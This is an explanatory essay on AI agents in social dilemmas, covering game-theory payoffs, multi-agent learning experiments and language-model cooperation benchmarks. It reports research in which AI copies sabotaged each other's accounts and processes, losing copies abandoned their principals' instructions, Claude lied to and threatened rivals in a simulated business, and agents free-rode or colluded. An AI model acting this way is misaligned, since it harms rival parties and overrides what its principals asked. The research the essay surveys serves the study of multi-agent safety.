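# AI agents and humans in social dilemmas: safety problems that single-agent work leaves open

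## Social dilemmas, and why making each agent safe may not be enough

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if everyone cooperates. Fishing crews that share a stock of cod face one, because each crew earns more by landing another tonne, but the stock collapses if every crew does so. Countries face another over climate change, since each pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly among people, firms or animals. AI agents, which are software systems that act for someone rather than only answer questions, now take part in them too. They make bookings, bargain, set prices and write code, and they do so among people and other agents with different aims.

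Most AI safety research studies whether a single AI system does what its user or maker wants. In a social dilemma, every system can do this and everyone can still end up worse off than necessary.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

Cooperating means acting for the joint benefit at some loss or risk to oneself, while defecting means acting for one's own gain at the others' expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

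| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 4 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting therefore gives an expected advantage of one point, however likely the partner is to cooperate. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 point each.

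Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also the worst outcome for welfare, the sum of the payoffs of everyone affected. Welfare is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one player exploits the other, and 2 when both defect.

Two motives push the players there, which Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, calls greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, here 4 minus 3. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, here 1 minus 0. On Baumann's definition, a two-player game is a social dilemma if greed or fear (or both) is above zero and mutual cooperation still beats three alternatives: mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, and an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim. In the table above, that even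 chance is worth 2 on average, while mutual cooperation is worth 3.

Two other well-known dilemmas rearrange the same four numbers. Swapping the 0 and the 1 makes mutual defection the worst result and gives Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Swapping the 3 and the 4 instead gives the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone.

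| Game | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Greed | Fear | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

These games need different solutions. In the Stag Hunt, it is enough to assure each player that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, a hunter does best to cooperate whenever the chance that the partner will cooperate is above one half. In Chicken, assurance makes things worse, because a player who is sure that the other will swerve does best to drive on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best to defect whatever they believe about the partner, so cooperation requires changing the payoffs or having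 the players meet again.

Players who meet repeatedly can reciprocate by cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not, or by taking turns. The simplest reciprocal strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, while a player who always defects earns 4 once and then 1 a round. When both players use tit-for-tat, neither gains by switching to another strategy as long as the chance of another round is always at least one third. A known weakness, which Baumann also notes, is that one mistaken defection can set off a long chain of retaliation. More forgiving versions sometimes do better for that reason. Tit-for-tat also requires players to recognise a partner and remember what that partner did.

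### What a test of one agent can and cannot show

Single-agent safety is the study of whether one AI system behaves as its designer or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) intends, with everything else treated as the system's environment. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a paper about AI agents that run down a shared energy reserve, lists the traditional worries: objectives that leave out something important, harmful side effects, high scores that a system earns without doing what the score should measure, dangerous experimentation, and poor behaviour when conditions differ from those in training. An engineer can look for each of these faults in a single system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the vast majority of AI safety research concerns a single AI system, often with a single human implicitly in view.

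That picture rests on assumptions that researchers seldom write down. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, name three: the rules by which the world responds do not depend on how the agent behaves; conditions after release match those in training and testing; and other agents are patterns to predict, not parties who will respond to the agent. The standard mathematical model of a learning agent builds in the first assumption. It contains a fixed probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of reaching situation *s′* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Once other parties watch the agent and adjust, that probability depends on the agent's whole way of acting, its policy π, and should be written *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A test in which the other parties do not adjust measures the first probability, but the user's results depend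 on the second.

Suppose two people each ask an AI assistant to find them a good table for Friday evening. An assistant cooperates if it books one table and leaves the rest for others. It defects if it does what Hammond and colleagues imagine, reserving tables all over town within minutes and letting its user cancel the spares later. If both assistants cooperate, both users dine well (a payoff of 3 each). If only one defects, its user gets the best choice of tables (4) and the other user eats at home (0). If both defect, restaurants start to overbook and demand deposits, and both users have a poor evening (1 each).

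Each assistant is perfectly loyal to its user, so it hoards, because hoarding earns its user one more point whatever the other assistant does. As a result, each user gets 1 point when each could have got 3.

Neither assistant has malfunctioned, misread its instructions, gamed a score or worked against its user. A careful test would not have caught the problem either, because against any fixed counterpart, cooperative or not, an assistant that hoards scores one point higher than one that books a single table. A developer who always picked the better scorer would always pick the hoarder. One user can't solve the problem alone, since replacing a hoarding assistant with a considerate one lowers that user's score from 1 to 0 for as long as the other assistant keeps hoarding.

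The numbers in this example are assumed, so it shows only that such a loss is possible. We would need evidence to know how many of the tasks people give to real agents have this structure.

### From Baumann's argument to a list of failures

In a master's thesis at University College London, Baumann argues that if machine learning keeps improving, learning agents (systems that act and change their behaviour in response to rewards or experience) will spread through society. They will then interact with people and with one another in complicated settings, some of which will be social dilemmas. The usual view of a single learner in an environment may be inadequate there, with results ranging from waste to disaster. Baumann worries most about escalating conflicts between agents, or between agents and people, in systems on which physical safety depends.

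Learning makes the problem harder than the payoff table suggests. When two agents learn at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing because the other is changing. Standard learning methods can fail here because they rely on a stable environment. One chapter of the thesis tests a possible remedy, an outside planner that rewards learning agents for cooperating.

By 2026, researchers had largely stopped treating widespread interaction between AI agents as hypothetical. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the red team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats a large increase in these interactions as imminent. The researchers think it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those between people before anyone knows what makes agent interactions go well.

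Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, extended the argument to the kind of system now in use, models that learn from very large amounts of text. One of the 18 foundational problems they list is that single-agent safety does not ensure multi-agent safety. They base this on a basic result of game theory, that a choice that is best for an agent on its own can leave everyone worse off, including that agent, once others are choosing strategically too. They define a system as aligned when it is trying to behave as some human actor intends, and they take that actor to be the developer. By this definition, the hoarding assistant is aligned if its developer intends it to get its user the best possible table.

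They also make two points about language models. Interactions with other agents make up a small part of these models' training, so how the models treat others depends heavily on what they learned from human writing, which includes altruism and respect for norms but also spite and jealousy. And because training a large model is so expensive, many agents share the same underlying model and may fail in the same way at the same time.

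Anwar and colleagues also doubt that results about simpler learning agents carry over directly to language models, which have no explicit payoff to maximise and show many of the biases of the people whose text they learned from. This weakens the simple argument, since a language model will not necessarily defect just because defection has a payoff one point higher. The payoff table shows what an agent has reason to do if it competently pursues its user's payoff, which today's agents do unevenly.

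In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sorted the possible failures by the agents' goals and by what everyone else wants from the agents. The foundation is a charity that funds work on cooperation among AI systems and people.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To show that it can happen, the team trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both copies aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so inspecting one driver alone would not reveal a fault.

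Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Most social dilemmas are conflicts in this sense. The two hoarding assistants are in conflict even though neither is hostile, and so are crews that empty a fishery.

Collusion is cooperation that the rest of society does not want. The usual example is sellers who keep prices high together. In the payoff table, cooperating raises two such sellers' payoffs from 1 each to 3 each, a joint gain of 4. If their customers lose more than 4 in total, welfare falls, because welfare counts everyone affected, not just the players. Always cooperating with the agents it meets therefore does not by itself make an agent safe, because safety also depends on which agents it cooperates with and who loses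 as a result.

### Would alignment with everyone's welfare be enough?

A critic can reply that the loyal assistants are badly aligned, since nobody should want an assistant that serves its user however much it harms others. If both assistants aim to maximise total welfare instead, the dilemma disappears. Cooperating then produces a higher total than defecting whatever the other assistant does: 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator, and 4 rather than 2 against a defector. On this view, solving the dilemma requires no theory of multi-agent safety.

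The critic's argument doesn't rely on altruism either, because both users prefer 3 to 1. A competent assistant that understood its user's interests would foresee the trap and look for a deal with the other assistant, much as two good lawyers settle a case that would be too expensive for either client to fight. On this view, the collective failures are failures of alignment or competence, and progress on either would reduce them.

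If every agent had the same welfare goal and could talk to the others, most of what makes social dilemmas hard would go away. The difficulty is getting agents into that position.

Agents have different principals. Users pay for assistants that act for them, and a developer whose assistant regularly gave way to strangers would lose customers to one whose assistant did not. Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge. Appealing to everyone's welfare does not resolve such conflicts, because people disagree about what welfare is. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values vary between groups, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI, so they do not give alignment a single target.

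An experiment by Anthropic illustrates divided loyalty. The researchers told three copies of one model to translate the same piece of software, each into a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. With every model they tested, the copies fought by disabling one another's accounts and writing programs to kill one another's processes. The fighting ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs with the model Mythos 5, but in most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it ended by force or did not end.

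The critic can fairly cite the Mythos result, since something in that model made peace more likely. But in several of the peaceful runs, the copies held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers then gave up what they had been instructed to do. These copies reached peace by setting aside some principals' wishes, and a test of loyalty to one user doesn't measure whether those principals would have approved.

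Shared goals do not guarantee success either. The two drivers had the same goal and still blocked the ambulance. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Their experiment also used old models with deliberately incompatible training, so it is weak evidence of how often these failures happen.

Evidence from newer models is more worrying, though it concerns a somewhat different problem. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of models on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and software company. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical standards less well. Members who worked on a narrow part of the job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved members did not correct the others. *Aligning AI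 Teams* (2026) confirms the gap for Claude models and reports that making one agent responsible for safety and giving the whole team a shared safety document is an effective fix.

None of these teams was in a social dilemma, because all the members worked for one client. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues to support the view that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned, but concedes that neither their work nor similar studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that existing safety training does not reliably carry over from one agent to a group.

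The last difficulty is that uncooperative agents can exploit a cooperative one. Suppose an agent that maximises total welfare plays ten rounds against a committed defector. If it considers each round separately, it cooperates every time, because cooperating gives a total of 4 and defecting gives a total of 2. Its user ends with nothing and the defector with 40. This is exploitation, which means gaining by taking advantage of another party's cooperation, ignorance or predictable reactions, but nothing has gone wrong by the agent's own standard. A tit-for-tat agent would get nothing in the first round and defect from then on, finishing with 9 to the defector's 13.

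A more far-sighted welfare maximiser would also retaliate, hoping to bring the defector round to mutual cooperation, which is worth 60 over ten rounds. The critic can repair the proposal this way, but doing so turns a claim about what the agent values into a claim about how it responds to others, including when it retaliates, how quickly it forgives, and whether it can tell a mistake from an attack. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli accordingly lists exploitability alongside alignment and altruism, as a separate property of agents that needs its own study.

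The deal between two competent assistants works only if each can rely on the other to keep it. In a single round with no penalty for breaking a promise, defecting still scores one point more than cooperating, even after both have promised to cooperate. Anthropic found that talk alone was not enough in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. Better agents may well negotiate better, but they will still need something that makes them keep their agreements.

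### Is this just economics?

The other objection is that collective failures are real but not new. A company is already a loyal agent of its owners, yet societies rely on quotas, rather than good conduct inside each company, to protect fisheries. Competition law deals with price-fixing, courts deal with broken contracts, and a bad reputation punishes cheats without the state's help. Baumann himself cites police, courts and norms against violence as proof that societies can bring severe dilemmas under control.

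Markets should also help, because users can drop an agent that keeps starting conflicts. If AI is a tool whose effects pass through people and institutions, like those of any other technology, it makes sense to strengthen the institutions. A research field devoted to games between AI agents may then be a poor use of talent, since well-aligned agents would have much the same coordination problems as the people they act for.

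Trivedi and colleagues reply that competition and evolution do produce cooperation, but under certain conditions: the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly, reputation and punishment have some force, and selection acts before the damage builds up. Agents often deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or deploy them through a front. Anthropic observes that agents come to market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Tilli also judges that most of the norms and institutions that protect people's dealings with one another have no counterpart yet for agents.

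This reply shows a gap that may be temporary. Agents may have no reputation, but their principals and makers do, and a court can hold a company liable for what its software did. Legislators could also require agents to carry lasting identities. Großmann answers the "normal technology" view by saying that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and that their adaptation can create new risks. That is true, but institutions have also solved past problems by adapting. If nothing about AI agents changes the dilemmas themselves, the objection is right, and the work belongs mainly to lawyers, regulators and economists.

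The dispute is therefore about whether something does change. Five differences are plausible, and experiments and real deployments can provide evidence for or against each. Simple games alone will not settle them. Tilli warns that the Prisoner's Dilemma was probably in language models' training data, that the models play differently when the task is worded differently, that they may recognise when they are being tested, and that apparent cooperation sometimes reflects a lack of strategic skill.

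Speed is one of the five. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a developer can change an agent's behaviour in days, while organisations take months to adjust and laws can take years. If this difference in speed matters, harm should appear before the usual correction arrives, and slowing the agents down should reduce it.

Scale also matters. Many institutions work because taking a great deal from them requires time and money, and agents greatly reduce both. When Anthropic had agents share a computing system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. People rarely overload shared systems by this much.

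Thousands of agents may run on the same model, and such agents tend to think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their shared code the same name. This similarity could help agents cooperate. If two players are certain to make the same choice, they can only both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Some decision theorists conclude that each should cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues take this argument seriously for AI agents. But similarity could also lead all the agents to defect at once, as the agents in Anthropic's repeated game did, and we cannot tell from theory which effect will be stronger.

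Like people, agents can learn how their partners respond, but an agent may do so over far more encounters and with more patience. It may find that it gains more by exploiting a partner's habits than by using them to cooperate. Baumann describes a learning method in which an agent deliberately steers how the other player learns. This produces cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may not do so in other games, because the method is meant to benefit the agent using it.

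The fifth difference is that people may not treat a machine as fairly as they treat one another. If so, an agent that behaves exactly as a considerate person would could still fail to get the cooperation that person would get.

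## Agents that learn to defect on one another

The two restaurant assistants hoard tables because, by assumption, each does whatever earns its user the most. An agent can learn the same behaviour without anyone giving it a strategy. It starts by acting more or less at random and repeats whatever brought it more reward, which is enough to make it defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why simple learners stop cooperating

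Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times and neither remembers earlier rounds. The first cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. Weighting each payoff by its chance of coming up gives the first player's expected payoff:

3*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *p*)*q* + 1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* + 3*q*

The terms in *pq* cancel, so cooperating lowers the first player's payoff by 1 point for each unit of *p*, whatever the second player does. The second player's payoff, 1 − *q* + 3*p*, rises by 3 points for each unit of *p*, and the total, 2 + 2*p* + 2*q*, rises by 2.

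Now let both agents learn by gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods. Each agent works out how its own payoff changes with its own probability of cooperating, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the payoff. The slope is always −1, so both probabilities fall. If both start at 0.25 and move by 0.05 at a time, this happens:

| Step | Chance that each cooperates | Payoff to each | Joint payoff |
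|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both agents end every step worse off, even though each calculates that its own change is an improvement. In the first step, an agent gains 0.05 from its own change and loses 0.15 from its partner's. Neither accounts for the other's learning, because each treats the other as part of its environment.

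Agents that start out more cooperative still learn to defect, but more slowly. Starting at 0.95, they take 19 steps instead of five. A learner that only tracks the average score for each action also learns to defect, because against a partner who cooperates a quarter of the time, cooperating averages 0.75 points and defecting averages 1.75.

Two changes could stop the agents from learning to defect. One is to have them remember past rounds and respond to them. Cooperating now can then raise the partner's *q* later, so the slope need not be −1. The other is to change the rewards. If each agent also receives a fraction *w* of its partner's payoff, the slope becomes −1 + 3*w*, and learning leads towards cooperation when *w* is above one third.

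### Gathering: cooperation as a course of behaviour

In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind began to study social dilemmas in simple video games. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) started from the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but argued that a payoff table leaves out too much because it treats cooperation as a single move. A fishing crew cooperates over a whole season, through how often it sails and what it does when other crews overfish. Cooperation in this sense is a property of an agent's whole policy, and it comes in degrees.

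In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and reappears some time after it is collected. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. A single shot is not enough to classify an agent as a defector, so the researchers measured how often agents fired while both were in play.

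Each agent learned from its own rewards over 40 million steps of play. When apples came back slowly, or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, the agents learned to fire often. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone, since one agent could not have picked them all. If the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

To test whether the game was a social dilemma, the researchers took peaceful agents trained with plentiful resources and aggressive agents trained with scarce ones, and paired them in every combination. Their average scores gave a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the settings that met the definition of a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

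The effect of network size on cooperation depended on the game. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks defected more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking fruit. In a companion game called Wolfpack, two wolves get a larger reward if they are close together when one catches the prey. Larger networks led to more cooperation there, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. The networks were tiny, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about modern systems. The explanation may still apply, because more capable agents can learn behaviour that was too difficult before, whether or not it is cooperative.

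### Harvest: one careful agent, many careless ones

Harvest is closer to the fishery. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced this game, in which apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. A patch that agents have picked bare stays bare until the game restarts. An agent playing alone learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, so testing it alone would have revealed no problem.

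Groups of the same kind of learner went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 games, they acted at random, apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was near its peak. In the second, they became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random, and no apples were left by about the middle of each game.

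From around the 1,500th game, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps, rather than to restrain their own picking. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

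In a further experiment, only one agent out of twelve could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably inside it and collected more than they did. Inequality rose on maps whose layout made it easier to shut others out. Perolat and colleagues also measured equality, sustainability and peace, because the total harvest would not have revealed any of this. Total payoff recovered while the agents fought more and more.

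Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, tested reputation as a more peaceful way to achieve sustainability. Agents form opinions of the others they see and pass these on to neighbours, and an agent's own reputation affects its reward. In Harvest, spreading reputations raised the rewards from the game and made behaviour more peaceful and sustainable. But the designer had decided in advance which actions count as good and had tied reputation to reward. The experiment shows that gossip can spread an incentive through a group of learners, but not whether they would develop such a system on their own.

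### Cleanup and the value of shared rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied Harvest alongside a game called Cleanup in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water supply, so agents cooperate by cleaning rather than by holding back, as they do in Harvest. Cleaning earns no reward, and anyone can pick the apples that result. The game begins with so much waste that no apples can grow.

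Groups of five standard learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes and colleagues then made the agents dislike inequality by lowering an agent's reward when it earned either more than the others (a crude form of guilt) or less (a crude form of envy). Guilt worked well in Cleanup, provided enough agents had it. Envy worked better in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because envious agents used a beam to fine those that overharvested.

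Guilt can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which agents cooperate only if they expect the others to. An agent that defects on a cooperator earns 4 points, and its victim earns 0. If guilt subtracts more than a quarter of that gap from the defector's payoff, defecting is worth less than the 3 points from cooperating. An agent facing a defector has nothing to feel guilty about, though, and still does better by defecting.

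In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents extra reward for actions that changed what other agents did, and collective reward rose in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one run, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples they could not see. The researchers warn that an agent can also influence others in uncooperative ways.

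In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built fast versions of nine of these games and trained the same kind of agent under different reward rules. The rules ranged from giving each agent only its own reward to giving all agents a common reward. At an intermediate ratio of 0.5, a point earned by another player is worth half as much to an agent as a point of its own. The table gives average returns for six of the games.

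| Game | What cooperating means | Own reward only | Ratio of 0.5 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Clearing waste so that apples grow | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | Leaving apples so that more grow | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which makes them worth more | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Coins | Leaving the other player's coins alone | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 741 | 726 |
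| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens before meeting others | 144 | 260 | 227 |

In all nine games, agents that received only their own reward did worse than agents that shared a common reward. The difference was largest in Clean Up, where at least three agents have to clean before any apples grow. But complete sharing was not always best. An agent that receives a common reward has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and it can idle while others work.

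The amount of reward sharing needed also varied by game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it must exceed one third. In Coop Mining, a ratio of 0.25 was enough for nearly the best result. Harvest: Open needed a fully common reward, and a single selfish agent could do severe damage there because it would pick the last apple in a patch.

In the main training runs of Guo and colleagues, all the agents in a game shared one neural network, but they still behaved selfishly when each was rewarded for its own score. This bears on the hope that similar agents will cooperate because they expect to make the same choice. Standard learning reinforces whichever action earned more reward for the agent that took it, given what the others happened to do, so it does not use that reasoning.

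These experiments support the derivation in far richer settings, but their designers chose the games because they were dilemmas. The agents also began with no knowledge, whereas language models begin with habits learned from human writing. Developers then train these models further with rewards, which could create the same pressure to defect.

One case suggests that training can teach AI agents to defect on one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how Claude began to lie to and threaten rivals in a simulated vending business. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and it disappeared in a later model trained without these. Anderson also expects that rewarding agents for their apparent contribution to a joint task would encourage free-riding and false claims of credit.

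### Do models that reason more contribute less?

In a public-goods game, players contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and split equally among them, so each player is tempted to contribute nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the pot was multiplied by 1.6. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

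Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. An agent could spend 1 token to reward another member, which added 1 to that member's payoff, or to punish them, which subtracted 3. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not build relationships with particular partners. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The instructions gave the rules but set no goal.

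The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They based the design on an earlier experiment with people, which is the source of the table's first row.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | not reported |
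| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. Groups of o1-mini ended up contributing nothing, and these agents often explained their choices by appealing to equilibrium strategies or the advantage of free-riding. When the researchers changed the numbers in the game and told it as a story, the pattern held for the two models they retested, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini.

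The title is still stronger than the table supports. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the ordinary models in more than how long they reason. Within o3-mini, where only reasoning effort varied, more reasoning went with larger contributions. But the researchers ran the high-effort version only once, as they did o1-preview, so this trend is also uncertain.

A different problem is that o3-mini, at high effort, destroyed more through punishment than it gained through contributing. It earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Contributions add to the group's total and rewards leave it unchanged, so punishment must account for the loss. People in the earlier experiment also punished more often than they rewarded, and they sustained high contributions.

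*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about reasoning. The study varied how many past rounds seven open models could see and whether they reasoned before acting. The models played four dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and were told that another round would almost certainly follow. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a longer memory reduced cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see the last two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see the last 80. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

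A long record keeps old defections in view, and the agents went on responding to them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an invented one of equal length, full of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so length alone had not caused the decline. The way a model reasons also seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Cooperation often declined less when the models answered without reasoning first, but further training on examples of reasoning about future rounds raised cooperation by Mistral-7B in all four games, by between 15 and 79 percentage points at the longest memory.

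### Choices in high-stakes stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested whether models would make the socially better choice in situations that sound serious. They started with 1,612 entries from a database of AI risks and used GPT-5.1 to select those that involve several parties acting strategically. GPT-5.1 then wrote scenarios based on simple games and discarded the poor ones, which left 1,535. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

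Fifteen models each played against copies of themselves, reading every story once from each player's side. The copies could not communicate. Their two choices gave the highest possible total payoff in 61 per cent of cases overall, and in 47 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, Llama 3.3 70B in 84 per cent, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between general capability and success. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the ranking may be out of date, but the spread shows how much cooperation depends on developers' training choices.

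The 39 per cent failure rate combines defection with miscoordination. By the published averages, Prisoner's Dilemmas account for about 44 per cent of the failures. Nearly a fifth come from games in which both sides want to make matching choices but fail to, sometimes because they prefer different options. Two people who cannot talk might fail in the same way.

How the researchers presented a game strongly affected the results. Adding the payoffs as numbers to the stories lowered success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91 per cent of the time. This fits Jin's statement in the 2026 talk *Multi-Agent Generative AI* that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas that have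 no added mechanism for cooperation.

Such mechanisms helped, at least when the prompt described them. A trusted mediator who privately advises both sides raised the success rate by an average of 31 points across six models, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts and messages did harm because models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

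Conflict is not confined to games with payoff tables either, as the agents that fought over Anthropic's shared codebase showed.

### Models that cooperate more than people do

Other models seem to have the opposite tendency. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the options blue and yellow to avoid reminding the models of the prisoner's dilemma.

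People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed, as reciprocity would predict. Three of the models cooperated at nearly the same rate in both conditions. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round, and Gemma and Falcon cooperated in more than 87 per cent. The other two, Llama 3.1 and Phi, cooperated more when partners changed. Phi's rate rose from 28 per cent with a fixed partner to 50 per cent with changing partners.

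The human results also match the formula derived earlier, which gives an average payoff of 1 + 2*p* per round when the average rate of cooperation is *p*. Over 100 rounds, the formula predicts 157 points with changing partners and 212 with a fixed partner, and people earned 157 and 212.2. Qwen earned 300, the most that mutual cooperation allows, but it was playing another copy of itself. Against partners who cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, an agent that always cooperated would earn about 86 points and one that always defected about 186.

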